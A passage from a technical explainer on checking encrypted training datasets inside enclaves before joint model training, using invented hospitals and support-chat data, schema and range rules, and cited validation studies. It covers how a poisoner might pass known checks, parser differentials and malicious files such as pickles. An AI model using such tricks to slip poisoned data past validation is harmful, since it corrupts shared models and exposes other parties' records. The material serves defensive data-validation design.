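# Schema, Range and Declared-Statistics Checks on Sealed Training Contributions

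## Sealed training data and checks that run without a human reader

Organisations that hold the same kind of data can often train a better model together than any of them could alone, but law, contract or competition may prevent them from showing each other their data. Each organisation can instead encrypt its dataset so that only one agreed program, running inside protected hardware, can open it. The program then trains the model without any organisation seeing another's records. An organisation that supplies data is called a contributor, and its encrypted dataset is called a sealed contribution.

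Sealing keeps data secret but does not improve their quality. A table with the wrong units or invented patients can be encrypted as easily as a good one. However, the program can test each dataset before training on it. It can check whether the expected columns are present, the values are plausible, any rows repeat, and the averages match what the contributor stated beforehand. These checks take little computation, and when nobody may read the data, they are often the only inspection before training.

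Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to train a model to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. Hospital A has 60,000 rows of data, B has 30,000 and C has 10,000. Each row describes one stay: the patient's age, sex, weight in kilograms and blood creatinine (a measure of kidney function), a diagnosis code, the admission and discharge dates, and whether the patient returned. A cloud company runs the machine that trains the model, and none of the hospitals wants the company to see any patient records. These hospitals are invented, but Microsoft lists combining patient datasets across hospitals among the uses of its *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*. The service is still a limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to put personal data into it yet.

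### From the hospital to the enclave and out again

The protected hardware is an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) define it by two properties. The first is isolation, which prevents even the computer's operating system from inspecting or altering the computation. The second is remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere verify from a signed statement which program is running.

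Before any real data moves, the hospitals agree on the program, which contains both the checks and the training code. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a procedure in which the data owners create mock data, the operator tests the program on it in a debugging version of the system, and all parties approve the final version.

Hospital A then seals its table. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, an early design built at IBM. In CalTrain, each contributor encrypts its data with its own secret key and uploads the result. The encryption also produces an authentication tag, a short value that stops matching if anyone alters the encrypted file. The program later discards any batch whose tag doesn't match. This catches damage in transit and data from outsiders who lack a key, but not errors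 that were already in the table when hospital A encrypted it, because a table with errors still gets a valid tag.

Next the cloud company starts the enclave. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the process, the chip creates a fresh key to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys that key when the enclave stops. The chip also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with its own private key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so hospital A can confirm the signature comes from genuine hardware. The signed report also includes a new public key for communication, which ties the encrypted channel to this particular program, not just to a machine that has a valid report.

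The decryption key can now be sent to the enclave. In the terms of *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the IETF, the internet standards body, the enclave is the "attester", a "verifier" appraises its evidence, and the "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust it. In CalTrain, each contributor is the relying party and sends its key straight to the enclave. Cloud services more often keep the key in a vault with a release policy. Microsoft explains that the vault releases the key only if the claims in the attestation token match those in the policy.

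The protection depends largely on what the policy requires. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires a certain type of protected virtual machine and a compliance status, but it does not name a program. A hospital that copied it unchanged would have no assurance that the software opening its table contained the agreed checks. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at Google, where the access policy contains the full text of the permitted program and the hashes of the software that executes it. Google trains models for its Android keyboard this way, in one case on 17.8 million uploads. Those uploads come from phones and the models have at most 10 million parameters, but the hospitals need the same process from sealing to key release.

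Once it has the keys, the program decrypts the three tables, checks them, and accepts or rejects each one. It trains on the tables it accepts. A commitment, a short value that fixes a dataset's contents, can tie the data it trains on to the data it checked. In the hospitals' arrangement, only the verdicts and the trained model leave. The program, not the hardware, imposes this restriction. The Google system lets a program release any result unencrypted, and Daly and colleagues make the program's author responsible for anonymising it. Because a model can reveal training records, Daly and colleagues add noise during training under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the output.

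This kind of protection slows training less than the alternatives do. In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues report that enclaves and dataset commitments together reduced training throughput by about five percent in a prototype on a simple image task, a result they call preliminary. But Allen and colleagues point out that current server enclaves defend against hostile software and not against someone with physical access to the machine, and that the hospitals must trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the cloud company's guards.

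### Who is blind

A program that checks sealed data inside an enclave works on plaintext. "Blind" means that people cannot see the data, although the program can. The sample program that Daly and colleagues print is ordinary Python that fetches an upload, parses it according to a format description and adds up a named field. A line that rejects any age above 120 works the same way in an enclave as on a laptop.

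*Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, says that an organisation training on hidden data cannot assess the data's quality or even know whether they have the right format. This is true of the organisation's staff, but its code may still be able to check the data. The post expects automatic input validation to fill part of the gap, though it adds that much of the research had not yet reached practical software.

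However, code does not replace much of what people do with data. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six tasks for which engineers normally look at the data. One of them, checking that random examples have the expected size, data types and value ranges, is easy to turn into rules. The other five are looking at misclassified examples, looking at unknown words or classes, looking at groups on which the model does badly, labelling examples by hand, and finding groups that the training data underrepresent. In each of these, the person starts without knowing what to look for. The analysts interviewed for *Lessons Learned* (2022), a survey of industry practice, tended to recheck the quality of all their data because earlier preparation steps might have left flaws. They also went back to the data when a model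 did not work as expected, in case some points were corrupt.

Sealing the data hinders debugging after an alert most. Augenstein and colleagues consider a keyboard model whose preprocessing wrongly joins the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day" becomes a single unknown word. The count of unknown words jumps and triggers an automatic check, but the count doesn't identify the cause. An engineer with access to the data could find the fault by reading a few of the unknown words. Without access, the researchers trained a second model, with differential privacy, to generate typical unknown words. On public Stack Overflow text with the bug added, seven of the ten most likely were joined pairs such as "i have" and "you can"; without the bug, the list held programming terms such as "regex". The method works, at least for a fault this regular, but it requires training another model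 and letting that model's output leave the protected environment, which releases a good deal more information than a pass-or-fail verdict.

If the program rejects hospital B's table because too many weights are implausible, B can open its own file and find the ward that records weights in pounds. Hospitals A and C can't open that file, and neither can the engineer who wrote the rule. The only people able to investigate a rejection therefore work for the contributor whose data are in question. This is harmless if B made an honest mistake, but if B faked the rows, it learns from the rejection which rule to satisfy next time.

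Adjusting a rule to the data also becomes slow. Ordinarily, an engineer who sees that the limit on weight is too tight would change one number and run the check again. Here, changing the program changes its hash, so the hospitals must approve the new version and the release policies must allow it. The program could instead take its thresholds as input at run time, as the Google system permits for parameters. But each verdict reveals one bit of information about the data, and repeated runs can reveal more. Suppose a rule rejects any table containing an age above a limit. An operator who can choose the limit and run the rule without restriction can find the oldest patient's exact age, from 0 to 127, in seven runs. The hospitals therefore have a reason to fix the rules early, before anyone knows which rules will suit the data.

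*What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (2021) mentions some partial substitutes for open access to the data, including heavily aggregated views, small hand-made mock datasets that cover common cases, and access for a stated reason with every look logged. Mock datasets can show whether the checking code runs, but they are much less useful for choosing its limits because they contain only the mistakes their makers thought of.

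### What a check is

A check is a function *c* that takes a dataset *D* and returns either accept or reject. Microsoft's clean rooms already offer a very simple one. A query can carry a minimum row count *m*, and the service rejects the query if an input has fewer rows, so *c*(*D*) = accept if *D* has at least *m* rows, and reject otherwise. The minimum is there to protect privacy, because small groups are easy to identify, but it fits the definition above. A check may also take a second input, such as the statistics that the contributor declared or an outside population for comparison.

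A check makes a false acceptance when it accepts a dataset that is unfit for the training run, and a false rejection when it rejects one that is fit. Tightening a limit usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Adding checks has a similar effect if the program accepts only datasets that pass them all. Suppose twenty checks err independently and each wrongly rejects one sound dataset in a hundred. The chance that a sound dataset fails at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the data were open, someone would inspect the failure and accept the dataset. Only the contributor can inspect sealed data, so false rejections do more harm, and the people who write the rules are under pressure to set loose limits.

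The definition also limits what any check can detect, however well it is coded, because the function's output depends only on its inputs. If hospital C invents a patient whose row is identical, value for value, to one that a real patient would have produced, every check on the table must return the same verdict in both cases, since nothing in the file shows whether the patient exists.

### Accident, carelessness, gain and sabotage

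How much a check is worth depends on how the data came to be wrong, and four cases need separate treatment.

Accidental corruption is unintended damage, such as an export that stops halfway or a column in the wrong unit. It isn't designed to pass the checks, and it is often large. Augenstein and colleagues remark that mistakes in upstream processing tend to affect all or most of the data and to be obvious from one or a few examples. Checks that need little computation are most likely to work on this kind of corruption.

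A contributor may be careless without meaning to deceive anyone. Gu and colleagues allow for such participants, whose datasets are of low quality and contain wrong labels. Carelessness becomes harder to catch after a first rejection. If a careless hospital is told that creatinine values are missing, it may fill every gap with the same number, and the table then passes even though the real values are still missing.

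A contributor may also pad or fake data for gain, for example when payment depends on the number of rows or when only contributors receive the finished model. Hospital C, with 10,000 rows, might copy them five times with small changes to look as large as its partners. It wants its data accepted with the least effort and has no wish to harm the model, so a check can succeed against it by making faking data more work than collecting real data.

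The poisoner wants to change what the model learns and will work to get past the checks. One should assume that the poisoner knows the rules, because contributors have to examine the program before they entrust data to it, and in Google's system the program goes into a public log. An outsider who breaks into an honest hospital's systems and alters its table before sealing also counts as a poisoner. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* warns in its threat model that "encrypted data isn't necessarily trusted data". A hostile data owner may submit a malformed file to attack the parsing code, or a skewed one to extract information about the other parties. Google's remedies are careful parsing, which protects the program, and differential privacy, which protects the other parties' secrets. Neither was chosen to keep the model's behaviour sound.

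A verdict does not show which of the four cases produced it. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. The prize challenges that the UK and US governments ran on private training did little to test this, because the organisers supplied data in an agreed format with no invalid or poisoned records.

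### Running the checks without special hardware

A hospital that does not trust enclaves can use cryptography to compute the same functions. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing nothing about those inputs beyond what the result implies. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true, for instance that every age in a table lies between 0 and 120, without revealing the data. The choice of method affects whom the hospitals must trust and how much computation they need, but not which datasets a given check accepts. *SecDVA* (2026) describes a multiparty protocol for data markets in which a seller commits to a dataset, the joint computation tests it for basic well-formedness, and the protocol aborts if a test fails.

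Cryptography takes the most computing time when it is used for training and for running large models. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports that training a model for cell measurements for twenty passes over the data took about 1,200 seconds on three dedicated machines joined by a 5-gigabit link, and about 2,700 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. For a language model with seven billion parameters, Allen and colleagues cite roughly five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) under multiparty computation, whereas enclave hardware slows a model of similar size by less than seven percent. They also cite proving times of around a minute for networks with only 18 million parameters. Counting rows or comparing ages with a limit takes far less computation than running a neural network, so hospitals could reasonably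 use cryptography for the checks even where it would be impractical for training.

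## Format and schema conformance

Whatever technology runs the checks, the program must first read the file, which can be wrong in three ways. The file may not parse, which means the program can't turn its bytes into rows and fields. The fields may not match the schema, a machine-readable list that gives each field's type, its permitted values and whether it must be present. Or the file may match the schema, but its values may mean something other than what the schema's authors intended. A program can check for the first two problems using only the file and the schema. It can't check for the third that way, because the meaning of the values depends on how someone at the hospital produced them, which the file doesn't record.

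If a diagnosis in Hospital B's export contains a stray comma, that row has nine fields under a header with eight, and a strict parser stops there. If B writes sex as "1" and "2" where the hospitals agreed on "F" and "M", the file parses but breaks the schema. If B measures creatinine in milligrams per decilitre while A and C use micromoles per litre, every value is a valid decimal number in the right column but about 88 times too small.

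A file can also parse successfully and still be incomplete. If an export in JSON, a common text format for structured data, stops halfway through a list, the closing bracket is missing and parsing fails. But a plain table with one row per line still parses if it is cut off at the end of a line, and only a check on the number of rows can detect the loss.

### The constraints in a schema

Google's open-source library TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) is a convenient guide to what schemas can express, because TensorFlow publishes the exact condition for each alert. TFDV computes summary statistics for each field, such as the number of missing values and the largest value, and compares those statistics with the schema instead of comparing every row. It therefore has to go through the data only once.

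Four kinds of constraint do most of the work. The type constraint fails if a field holds text where the schema requires an integer. The presence constraint sets the smallest share of rows that must have a value:

*rows with a value ÷ all rows* < *min_fraction* → alert

The third constraint limits how many values a field may have in one row, which matters when a field is a list. The fourth names the permitted values. For text fields it can tolerate a few exceptions, through a parameter called *min_domain_mass*:

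*values outside the list ÷ all values* > 1 − *min_domain_mass* → alert

TFDV also raises an alert for a column that is in the data but not in the schema, and for a required column that is absent. A schema entry for creatinine might look like this:

```
feature {
  name: "creatinine_umol_l"
  type: FLOAT
  presence { min_fraction: 0.95 }
  value_count { min: 1 max: 1 }
  float_domain { disallow_nan: true }
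}
```

The schema setting that forbids NaN ("not a number") values is easy to forget. Many tools write NaN for a missing measurement, and TFDV reports NaNs only if the schema forbids them. Without this setting, a column full of NaNs may count as present.

The whole table for the three hospitals needs eight such entries, each with exactly one value per row. Numeric bounds are left out here.

| Field | Type | Rows that must have it | Permitted values |
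|---|---|---|---|
| age_years | integer | all | any integer |
| sex | text | all | F, M, U |
| weight_kg | decimal | 90% | no NaN |
| creatinine_umol_l | decimal | 95% | no NaN |
| diagnosis | text | all | agreed code list, for 99.9% of rows |
| admitted | text | all | a date written YYYY-MM-DD |
| discharged | text | all | a date written YYYY-MM-DD |
| returned_30d | integer | all | 0 or 1 |

Hospital A, with 60,000 rows, may leave creatinine empty in up to 3,000 of them and use an unlisted diagnosis code in up to 60. For Hospital C, with 10,000 rows, the limits are 500 and 10. The units in the field names help the person who prepares the export, but the program cannot test them. The alert for unexpected columns should be a strict rule here, because an extra column might contain patients' names.

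Chat data need a different schema. Suppose three companies want to fine-tune a chat model on customer-support conversations. Each record is a conversation, and each message has a role (who wrote it) and content (what they wrote).

| Field | Type | Number of values | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| record_id | text | one per record | unique in the file |
| messages | list | 2 to 50 per record | items with a role and a content, nothing else |
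| role | text | one per message | system, user, assistant |
| content | text | one per message | valid UTF-8, 1 to 20,000 characters |

This list still allows a conversation in which the assistant speaks five times in a row. The companies need a few extra lines of code to require that a system message appears only at the start, the user speaks next, user and assistant then alternate, and the assistant speaks last. They should also forbid content containing the special markers that the training code uses to separate turns, since these could make one message look like two.

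A schema constrains much less of a support conversation than of a hospital record. Five of the eight hospital fields accept only listed codes, two digits or a date in one format. Almost everything that matters in a support conversation is in the content field, where the schema accepts false answers, insults and replies in the wrong language as well as good replies.

### What such checks caught at Google

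The best-known production figures are from 2019. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe the system from which TFDV comes. Hundreds of Google's product teams were using it to check several petabytes of data a day. The paper's analysis covers more than 700 pipelines, each a recurring job that prepares data and trains a model. For a period of thirty days, the researchers recorded the share of pipelines in which each kind of alert fired. They counted an alert as fixed if the pipeline did not raise the same kind again over the next two days. The main rows of their table are these:

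| Alert | Pipelines in which it fired | Fixed, of those that fired |
|---|---|---|
| Column not in the schema | 10% | 65% |
| Required column missing | 6% | 53% |
| Unlisted value in a categorical field | 6% | 66% |
| Field present in too few examples | 3% | 82% |
| No data at all | 3% | 65% |
| Number outside its bounds | 1% | 77% |
| Wrong data type | under 1% | 100% |

Teams fixed every wrong data type, presumably because training code that expects a number fails when it gets text. They did not fix a third to a half of the more common alerts. Some of those were probably false alarms and others faults that nobody minded, but the figures don't separate the two. These pipelines also ran repeatedly, with engineers who could look at the data. A hospital exporting a table for the first time is likely to make more mistakes than a pipeline that has recently run successfully.

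Small differences in notation can hurt a model's performance. One Google team found that a text field was lower-case in live data but camel-case in the training data, so the model never learned the live values. The team lower-cased the training data and measured an improvement. The hospitals could have the same problem with heart failure, which one system writes as "I50.9" and another as "I509". A list of permitted codes would catch the mismatch.

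*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for reducing false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, the method raised precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier baseline.

### Networks whose data stay at home

Medical research networks are closer to the sealed case. Their members keep patient records on their own machines, convert them to a common format, and run the same checking code. The people who wrote the checks see only summaries, not individual rows.

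PCORnet, an American clinical research network, ran such checks on its members' databases in 2016. *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)* (Qualls, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) describes 13 rules that were applied to many tables and fields, for a total of 314 separate measures. Of the 64 databases that completed the process, 42 had at least one conformance error on the first run. Seventeen contained values outside the specification, 13 lacked required values, and 11 had errors in primary keys, the identifiers that must be unique in a table. Only two had a field with the wrong type, length or name.

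None of the 64 databases had a conformance error at the end, but they could not finish with one, and 18 other databases did not finish. The figure of 42 in 64 is more useful because it suggests that about two in three first exports break an agreed format somewhere, even when competent institutions prepare them with the specification to hand.

PCORnet's analysts also reviewed summary statistics for 53 databases, seeing only totals and charts, and raised 573 points with the databases' owners. Only 86 of these (15 percent) concerned conformance, so a conformance check would have missed most of them. The rest included implausible values, missing data and how owners had converted their records. During these discussions, owners corrected ICD-10 diagnosis codes that they had labelled as ICD-9 and added whole sources of data, such as billing records.

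The European evidence comes from the Data Quality Dashboard, a free tool from the OHDSI community, which develops open methods for health research. The tool expands 20 templates into more than 3,300 checks on databases in OMOP, OHDSI's common format. Each check computes the share of rows that fail and compares it with a threshold. In *Using the Data Quality Dashboard to Improve the EHDEN Network*, Blacketer, Voss and colleagues (2021) followed 15 institutions in ten countries as they converted their data. The table gives the share of checks that passed.

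| Check | First run | Last run |
|---|---|---|
| Field has the expected type | 99.7% | 100% |
| Expected field exists | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Reference points to an existing entry | 77.2% | 98.0% |
| Code belongs to the right domain | 70.8% | 96.5% |

For example, a disease code in a column for units of measurement is in the wrong domain. Types were almost never wrong, which was also true at PCORnet and Google. One reason may be that databases enforce types when they store data, which prevents most type errors before any check runs. Text files don't enforce types, so the type check is still useful for the text files that hospitals export and seal. But the hospitals should put most of their effort into code lists and required fields, where all three organisations found many more errors.

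The improvement took each institution between 2 and 33 runs of the tool, with a median of 4 runs and a median of 90 days between the first and last. A team of experts reviewed the results with the institutions and determined whether each failure came from the source data or the conversion program. When the institutions then took part in a vaccine safety study, the code ran without major format problems, but one institution found that most patients in the study group had no visit information. At another, many of the laboratory values the study needed had no standard unit.

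A database can pass most checks and still have such gaps. Blacketer, VanZandt and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Transparency Across a Global Data Network*, ran the tool on 39 databases and found that 97 percent of checks passed on average. Yet the share of people without any recorded measurement ranged from 4.4 percent in one database to 82.8 percent in another. A database like the second would be nearly useless for the hospitals' model, which needs creatinine.

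Not every failed check should lead to a rejection. A program that required a perfect score would have rejected both UK Biobank, a research database of half a million people, and the data from an African mental health network. *Transforming and evaluating the UK Biobank to the OMOP Common Data Model* reports that 3,399 checks passed on the final run and 18 failed. The researchers investigated all 18 failures and had expected them. Seven occurred because some codes had no standard equivalent, nine because of mistakes in manual mapping, and two because of the source data, which included 41 records of male infertility for people not registered as male. In the African network, described in *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data*, conformance scores of 94 to 97 percent fell short of 100 mainly because of minor structural issues, such as tables that the researchers had left blank on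 purpose.

Qualls and colleagues divided the checks into two kinds. Data owners must fix failures of "required" checks but may explain failures of "investigative" ones. Nobody reads explanations in an enclave, but the hospitals can still use this division if the program rejects a table only for failing required checks and reports investigative failures, if at all, only to the contributor.

### The drug companies' shared scripts

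The MELLODDY project went further and standardised the data preparation itself. Ten competing drug companies trained a joint model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, called assays. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) report in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the main dataset had about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays. Each company kept its data private and exchanged encrypted model updates with the others, without an enclave. But the companies had the same problem as the hospitals. Schuffenhauer writes in *Finding the right data preparation recipe* that no company could control how another prepared its data, so they had to trust each other.

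MELLODDY reduced the need for trust with a written manual and a shared program, MELLODDY-Tuner. Each company first extracted its data by hand into three tables, converting units and assigning each assay a type, and then ran the program on them. MELLODDY's instructions require the assay table to have all twelve columns, even if some are empty. Assay identifiers must be unique, and measured values must not be missing. The program writes separate files for chemical structures it could not process, duplicates, and values outside a credible range. It removes bad records and continues, whereas a pass-or-fail check would stop.

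The project also checked that every company had set up the program the same way. Each company ran the program, with its own copy of the settings and the secret key, on an identical small reference dataset, then hashed the output and compared the hash with one the project had circulated. A single wrong setting that affected the output would change the hash. A matching hash shows that two companies would process the same input identically, but not that their actual inputs were comparable. Unit conversions, for instance, were done by hand before this step, so the check didn't cover them.

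A shared format often still lets contributors record the same information in different places. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* reports that, among intensive-care registries that had all adopted OMOP, some recorded patients' other illnesses as conditions while others recorded them as observations. Every table would conform, because OMOP permits both, but a program that looked for diabetes in only one of those places would find none in some registries.

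### Fixing the schema before the data arrive

Engineers normally have a tool draft a schema from the first batch of data, correct it by hand, and revise it whenever an alert turns out to reflect a legitimate change. *Deequ: Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes an Amazon library that profiles a large dataset and suggests constraints from the results. TFDV lets engineers mark a field as planned, experimental or deprecated, and raises no alert when such a field is missing. The European hospitals similarly used the dashboard's default thresholds on the first run and later adjusted them to the peculiarities of each source, according to Blacketer, Schuemie and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)*.

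Sealing prevents this, since each revision would need another round of approval. The program could draft a schema inside the enclave from hospital A's table and apply it to the others, but then A's conventions would become the standard. If A departed from the agreement by coding sex as "1" and "2", the program would reject the tables from B and C, which followed it.

So the hospitals have to agree on the schema in advance, and they should write it as a machine-readable file. In many joint studies, the coordinating researcher still emails the required column names and their order, and *Open neuroinformatics infrastructure ecosystem for federated multisite studies* warns that preparing data locally in this way is slow and prone to error. Column names and types are rarely secret. Databricks shows them to all collaborators in its clean rooms, which are shared environments where approved code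 can use data that the collaborators can't see. The Swiss company Decentriq includes a schema verifier in the enclave module that runs database queries, according to its *Python SDK*.

Synthetic files partly make up for what the hospitals lose. Zinkevich and colleagues generated artificial data from the schema and ran the training code on them. Six percent of these runs found an error, either because the code assumed something the schema did not guarantee or because the schema was too loose. For example, the hospitals' code might take the logarithm of creatinine, which fails at zero, even though the schema permits zero. This test is especially valuable with sealed data because it requires no real records and exposes faults that would otherwise stop the joint run.

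The hospitals should also make deliberately invalid files, at least one for each constraint, and confirm that the program rejects them. Jenga, an open-source research library, automates a related experiment by damaging datasets in common ways and measuring how much a model's predictions worsen, which helps users decide which constraints are worth enforcing. The hospitals can also test the program on public data, since real records contain oddities that people writing test files would not think to invent. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes how MELLODDY researchers ran records from ChEMBL, an open database of molecules, through the same Tuner program that the companies used.

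The other substitute is a local dry run, in which each hospital runs the agreed checks on its own machine before sealing its table. The people who can correct the failing rows can then see the full list. PCORnet moved in this direction after its first round by giving its members a package that produces the whole report on site. The enclave must still repeat the checks, because the other hospitals have no proof that B ran them or that B sealed the file it tested. After honest dry runs, rejections in the enclave should be rare and will usually mean that a hospital sealed the wrong file.

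A dry run has to use the complete table. One institution in the European study had no duplicate visit identifiers on its first run but some on its last. The conversion probably worked on a small subset but introduced duplicates when the institution applied it to all the data.

### The parser as a way into the enclave

Before the program can apply any rule, it must run a parser, the code that turns a file into a table, on a file whose contents the contributor controls. A flaw in the parser is more dangerous here than in an ordinary pipeline because the program may hold the decrypted tables of all three hospitals at once, and only the program keeps them from leaving the enclave. If hospital C's file can make the parser execute C's instructions, C can read the patient records of A and B. Attestation does not detect this, because it covers the software as it was before the program opened the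 file.

Some file formats run code by design when loaded. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions chosen by the file's creator. Many older model and array files contain pickles. An enclave program should refuse any file that contains one.

In other formats the danger comes from bugs in the software that reads them. In April 2025 the maintainers of Apache Parquet, a widely used format for large tables, disclosed that a crafted file could execute code on the machine that read it. The flaw was in the part of a Java module that parses the schema embedded in the file. A contributor can also send a small compressed file that expands to many gigabytes. This reveals no data, but it can exhaust the enclave's memory and stop the run for everyone.

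A subtler trick relies on two parsers reading the same file differently. For example, a JSON record may contain the same field name twice, and some parsers keep the first value while others keep the last. If the checking code and the training code keep different values, C can pass the checks with an acceptable value and train the model on another. Parsing each file once and using the same parsed table for both checking and training prevents this.

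The hospitals have little need for a flexible format, so they can require plain UTF-8 text with one row per line, a fixed separator, exactly eight columns, a maximum line length and a maximum file size. The parser should reject anything else rather than try to repair it, because a wrong repair can turn one kind of error into another. This will cause some false rejections. For example, Excel may put an invisible marker at the start of a text file, which a strict parser could read as part of the first column's name. A hospital will discover this in the dry run and can quickly remove the marker. As a further safeguard, the program can parse each file in a separate process that can access only that hospital's data.

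### Two columns in each other's place

Suppose hospital B's export swaps the positions of the weight and creatinine values, which are both decimal numbers. The effect depends on how the program identifies columns. AWS's clean rooms documentation, *(Optional) Create a schema (advanced users)*, distinguishes mapped from positional schemas and covers files with and without column headers. If the file has headers and each name moved with its values, the program matches the names and reads the data correctly. If the file has no headers, or only the values moved, the program reads every weight as creatinine.

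A schema check can detect that two columns have been swapped only if their rules differ. The schema applies a rule *P*ᵢ to each column *i* and accepts the table if every column passes. If two columns have the same rule, swapping their contents swaps the two test results and leaves the verdict unchanged. This holds for any data, so coding the rule more carefully will not help.

In the hospitals' schema, the rules for weight and creatinine differ only in how many rows must have a value, which is 90 percent for weight and 95 percent for creatinine. If B has weights for 92 percent of its rows and creatinine for 97 percent, swapping the columns leaves the creatinine column 92 percent full, and the program rejects the table. If both columns are 97 percent full, the program accepts the swapped table, so it catches the swap only by luck. Numeric bounds are only a limited help, because many healthy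 adults have both a creatinine level in micromoles per litre and a weight in kilograms between 50 and 110. The admission and discharge dates have identical rules, so the schema can never detect a swap between them, but a rule that compares the two dates in each row would.

The companies with support conversations are better protected against swapped labels, as long as they keep the conversations as labeled turns. Swapping "user" and "assistant" throughout a file makes the assistant speak first and the user last, so the ordering rules reject the records. In a simpler format with one text field for the question and one for the answer, a swap would pass, and the model would learn to respond to answers with questions.

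In MELLODDY, such a mistake mostly affected the company that made it. The shared platform identified assays only by column number, and each company alone kept the list matching its numbers to assays. Oldenhof and colleagues gave each company its own final layer of the model, so a company that mixed up two numbers in its list would misread only its own predictions. The hospitals train a single model in which column four means creatinine for everyone, so B's mistake would also affect predictions for patients at A and C. Somebody at B could find the mistake by opening the parsed table during the dry run and checking the rows for a few patients they know.

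## Value ranges and relations between fields

The hospitals' schema accepts any integer as an age, so an age of one billion would pass. A range check tests that every value *x* in a column satisfies *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, where the hospitals fix the bounds *a* and *b* in advance. It needs two comparisons per value, which the program can make in the same pass over the file as the schema check.

### How far values inside the bounds can move an average

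A range check can't tell whether a value is true, but it limits how much a false value can change an average. Suppose a table has *n* rows, all the true values lie between *a* and *b*, and someone replaces a share *e* of them with other values between *a* and *b*. Each replacement changes a value by at most *b* − *a*. There are *en* replacements, so the column's sum changes by at most *en*(*b* − *a*). Dividing by *n* gives

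|new mean − true mean| ≤ *e*(*b* − *a*)

If a range check limits ages to between 0 and 120 and 1 percent of the rows are corrupted, the mean moves by at most 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 years. In hospital C's table of 10,000 rows, that is 100 false ages, and the mean would rise by the full 1.2 years only if all 100 patients were newborns recorded as 120. If the false ages replace those of 60-year-olds, the mean moves by at most 0.6 years. Without the check, a single age of one billion shifts the table's mean by about 100,000 years.

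The limit also holds if C adds invented rows instead of altering real ones, with *e* as their share of the enlarged table. It applies to proportions too: the column for returning patients holds only 0 and 1, so corrupting 1 percent of it moves the return rate by at most one percentage point. The limit is looser for the mean of the squared ages, which is used to compute the variance. Squared ages run from 0 to 14,400, so corrupting 1 percent of them can move their mean by up to 144.

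A range check does not limit *e*. If C invents every age, its own mean can lie anywhere from 0 to 120, but because C supplies a tenth of the pooled rows, the pooled mean moves by at most 12 years. The guarantee also covers only averages, and a model can learn something specific from a few rows. A hundred altered rows with the same rare diagnosis barely affect any average, but they may determine most of what the model learns about that diagnosis.

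The argument works only if every value lies inside the bounds. If the program allows a few values outside them and trains on those values, the limit no longer holds, because even one age of a billion is enough to break it. The program should therefore remove out-of-range values or replace each with the nearest bound, and separately reject the table if it contains too many of them.

Cryptographers apply the same reasoning to values that no server may see. In *Prio*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) describe a system in which each client splits its value into random shares and sends one to each of several servers, which add up what they receive. Without a check, one client could ruin the total by sending a huge number. Each client therefore also sends a proof that its value is valid, so a car can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h when the permitted range is 0 to 200, though it can still report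 60 when it is travelling at 90. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this, and define robustness to mean that malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their own values.

### Wrong values inside the range

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues describe an outage at Google in which an error produced a permitted value. A remote call that fetched one of a model's inputs began to fail for some of the data and returned the error code −1. The field held integers and its rules permitted −1, so the data looked normal. The model trained every day on the previous day's queries, including the inputs used for live predictions, so it soon learned to treat −1 as a normal value and performed worse on the affected data.

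A lower bound of 0 would have stopped the error if the field could never truly be negative. Engineers should therefore derive bounds from what a field measures rather than what its data type can store. This doesn't help when the error code is also a possible measurement. If hospital B's system writes 0 for an unknown age, the record passes the range check and the patient appears to be a newborn.

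Unit errors are a more common source of wrong values that look plausible. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites evidence that missing or inconsistent units affect as much as 14 percent of laboratory records in some systems. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes an international study of kidney patients, reports up to six units for creatinine in its data sources.

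Whether a range check notices a wrong unit depends on the conversion factor and the width of the range. If the error multiplies every value by *k*, a true value *x* still passes when *a* ≤ *kx* ≤ *b*. Suppose the hospitals allow weights from 20 to 300 kilograms and creatinine from 20 to 2,000 micromoles per litre:

| What B recorded | Factor *k* | True values that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds | 2.2 | 20 to 136 kg |
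| Creatinine in milligrams per decilitre | 1/88.4 | 1,768 to 2,000 µmol/L |
| Creatinine in milligrams per litre | 1/8.84 | 177 to 2,000 µmol/L |
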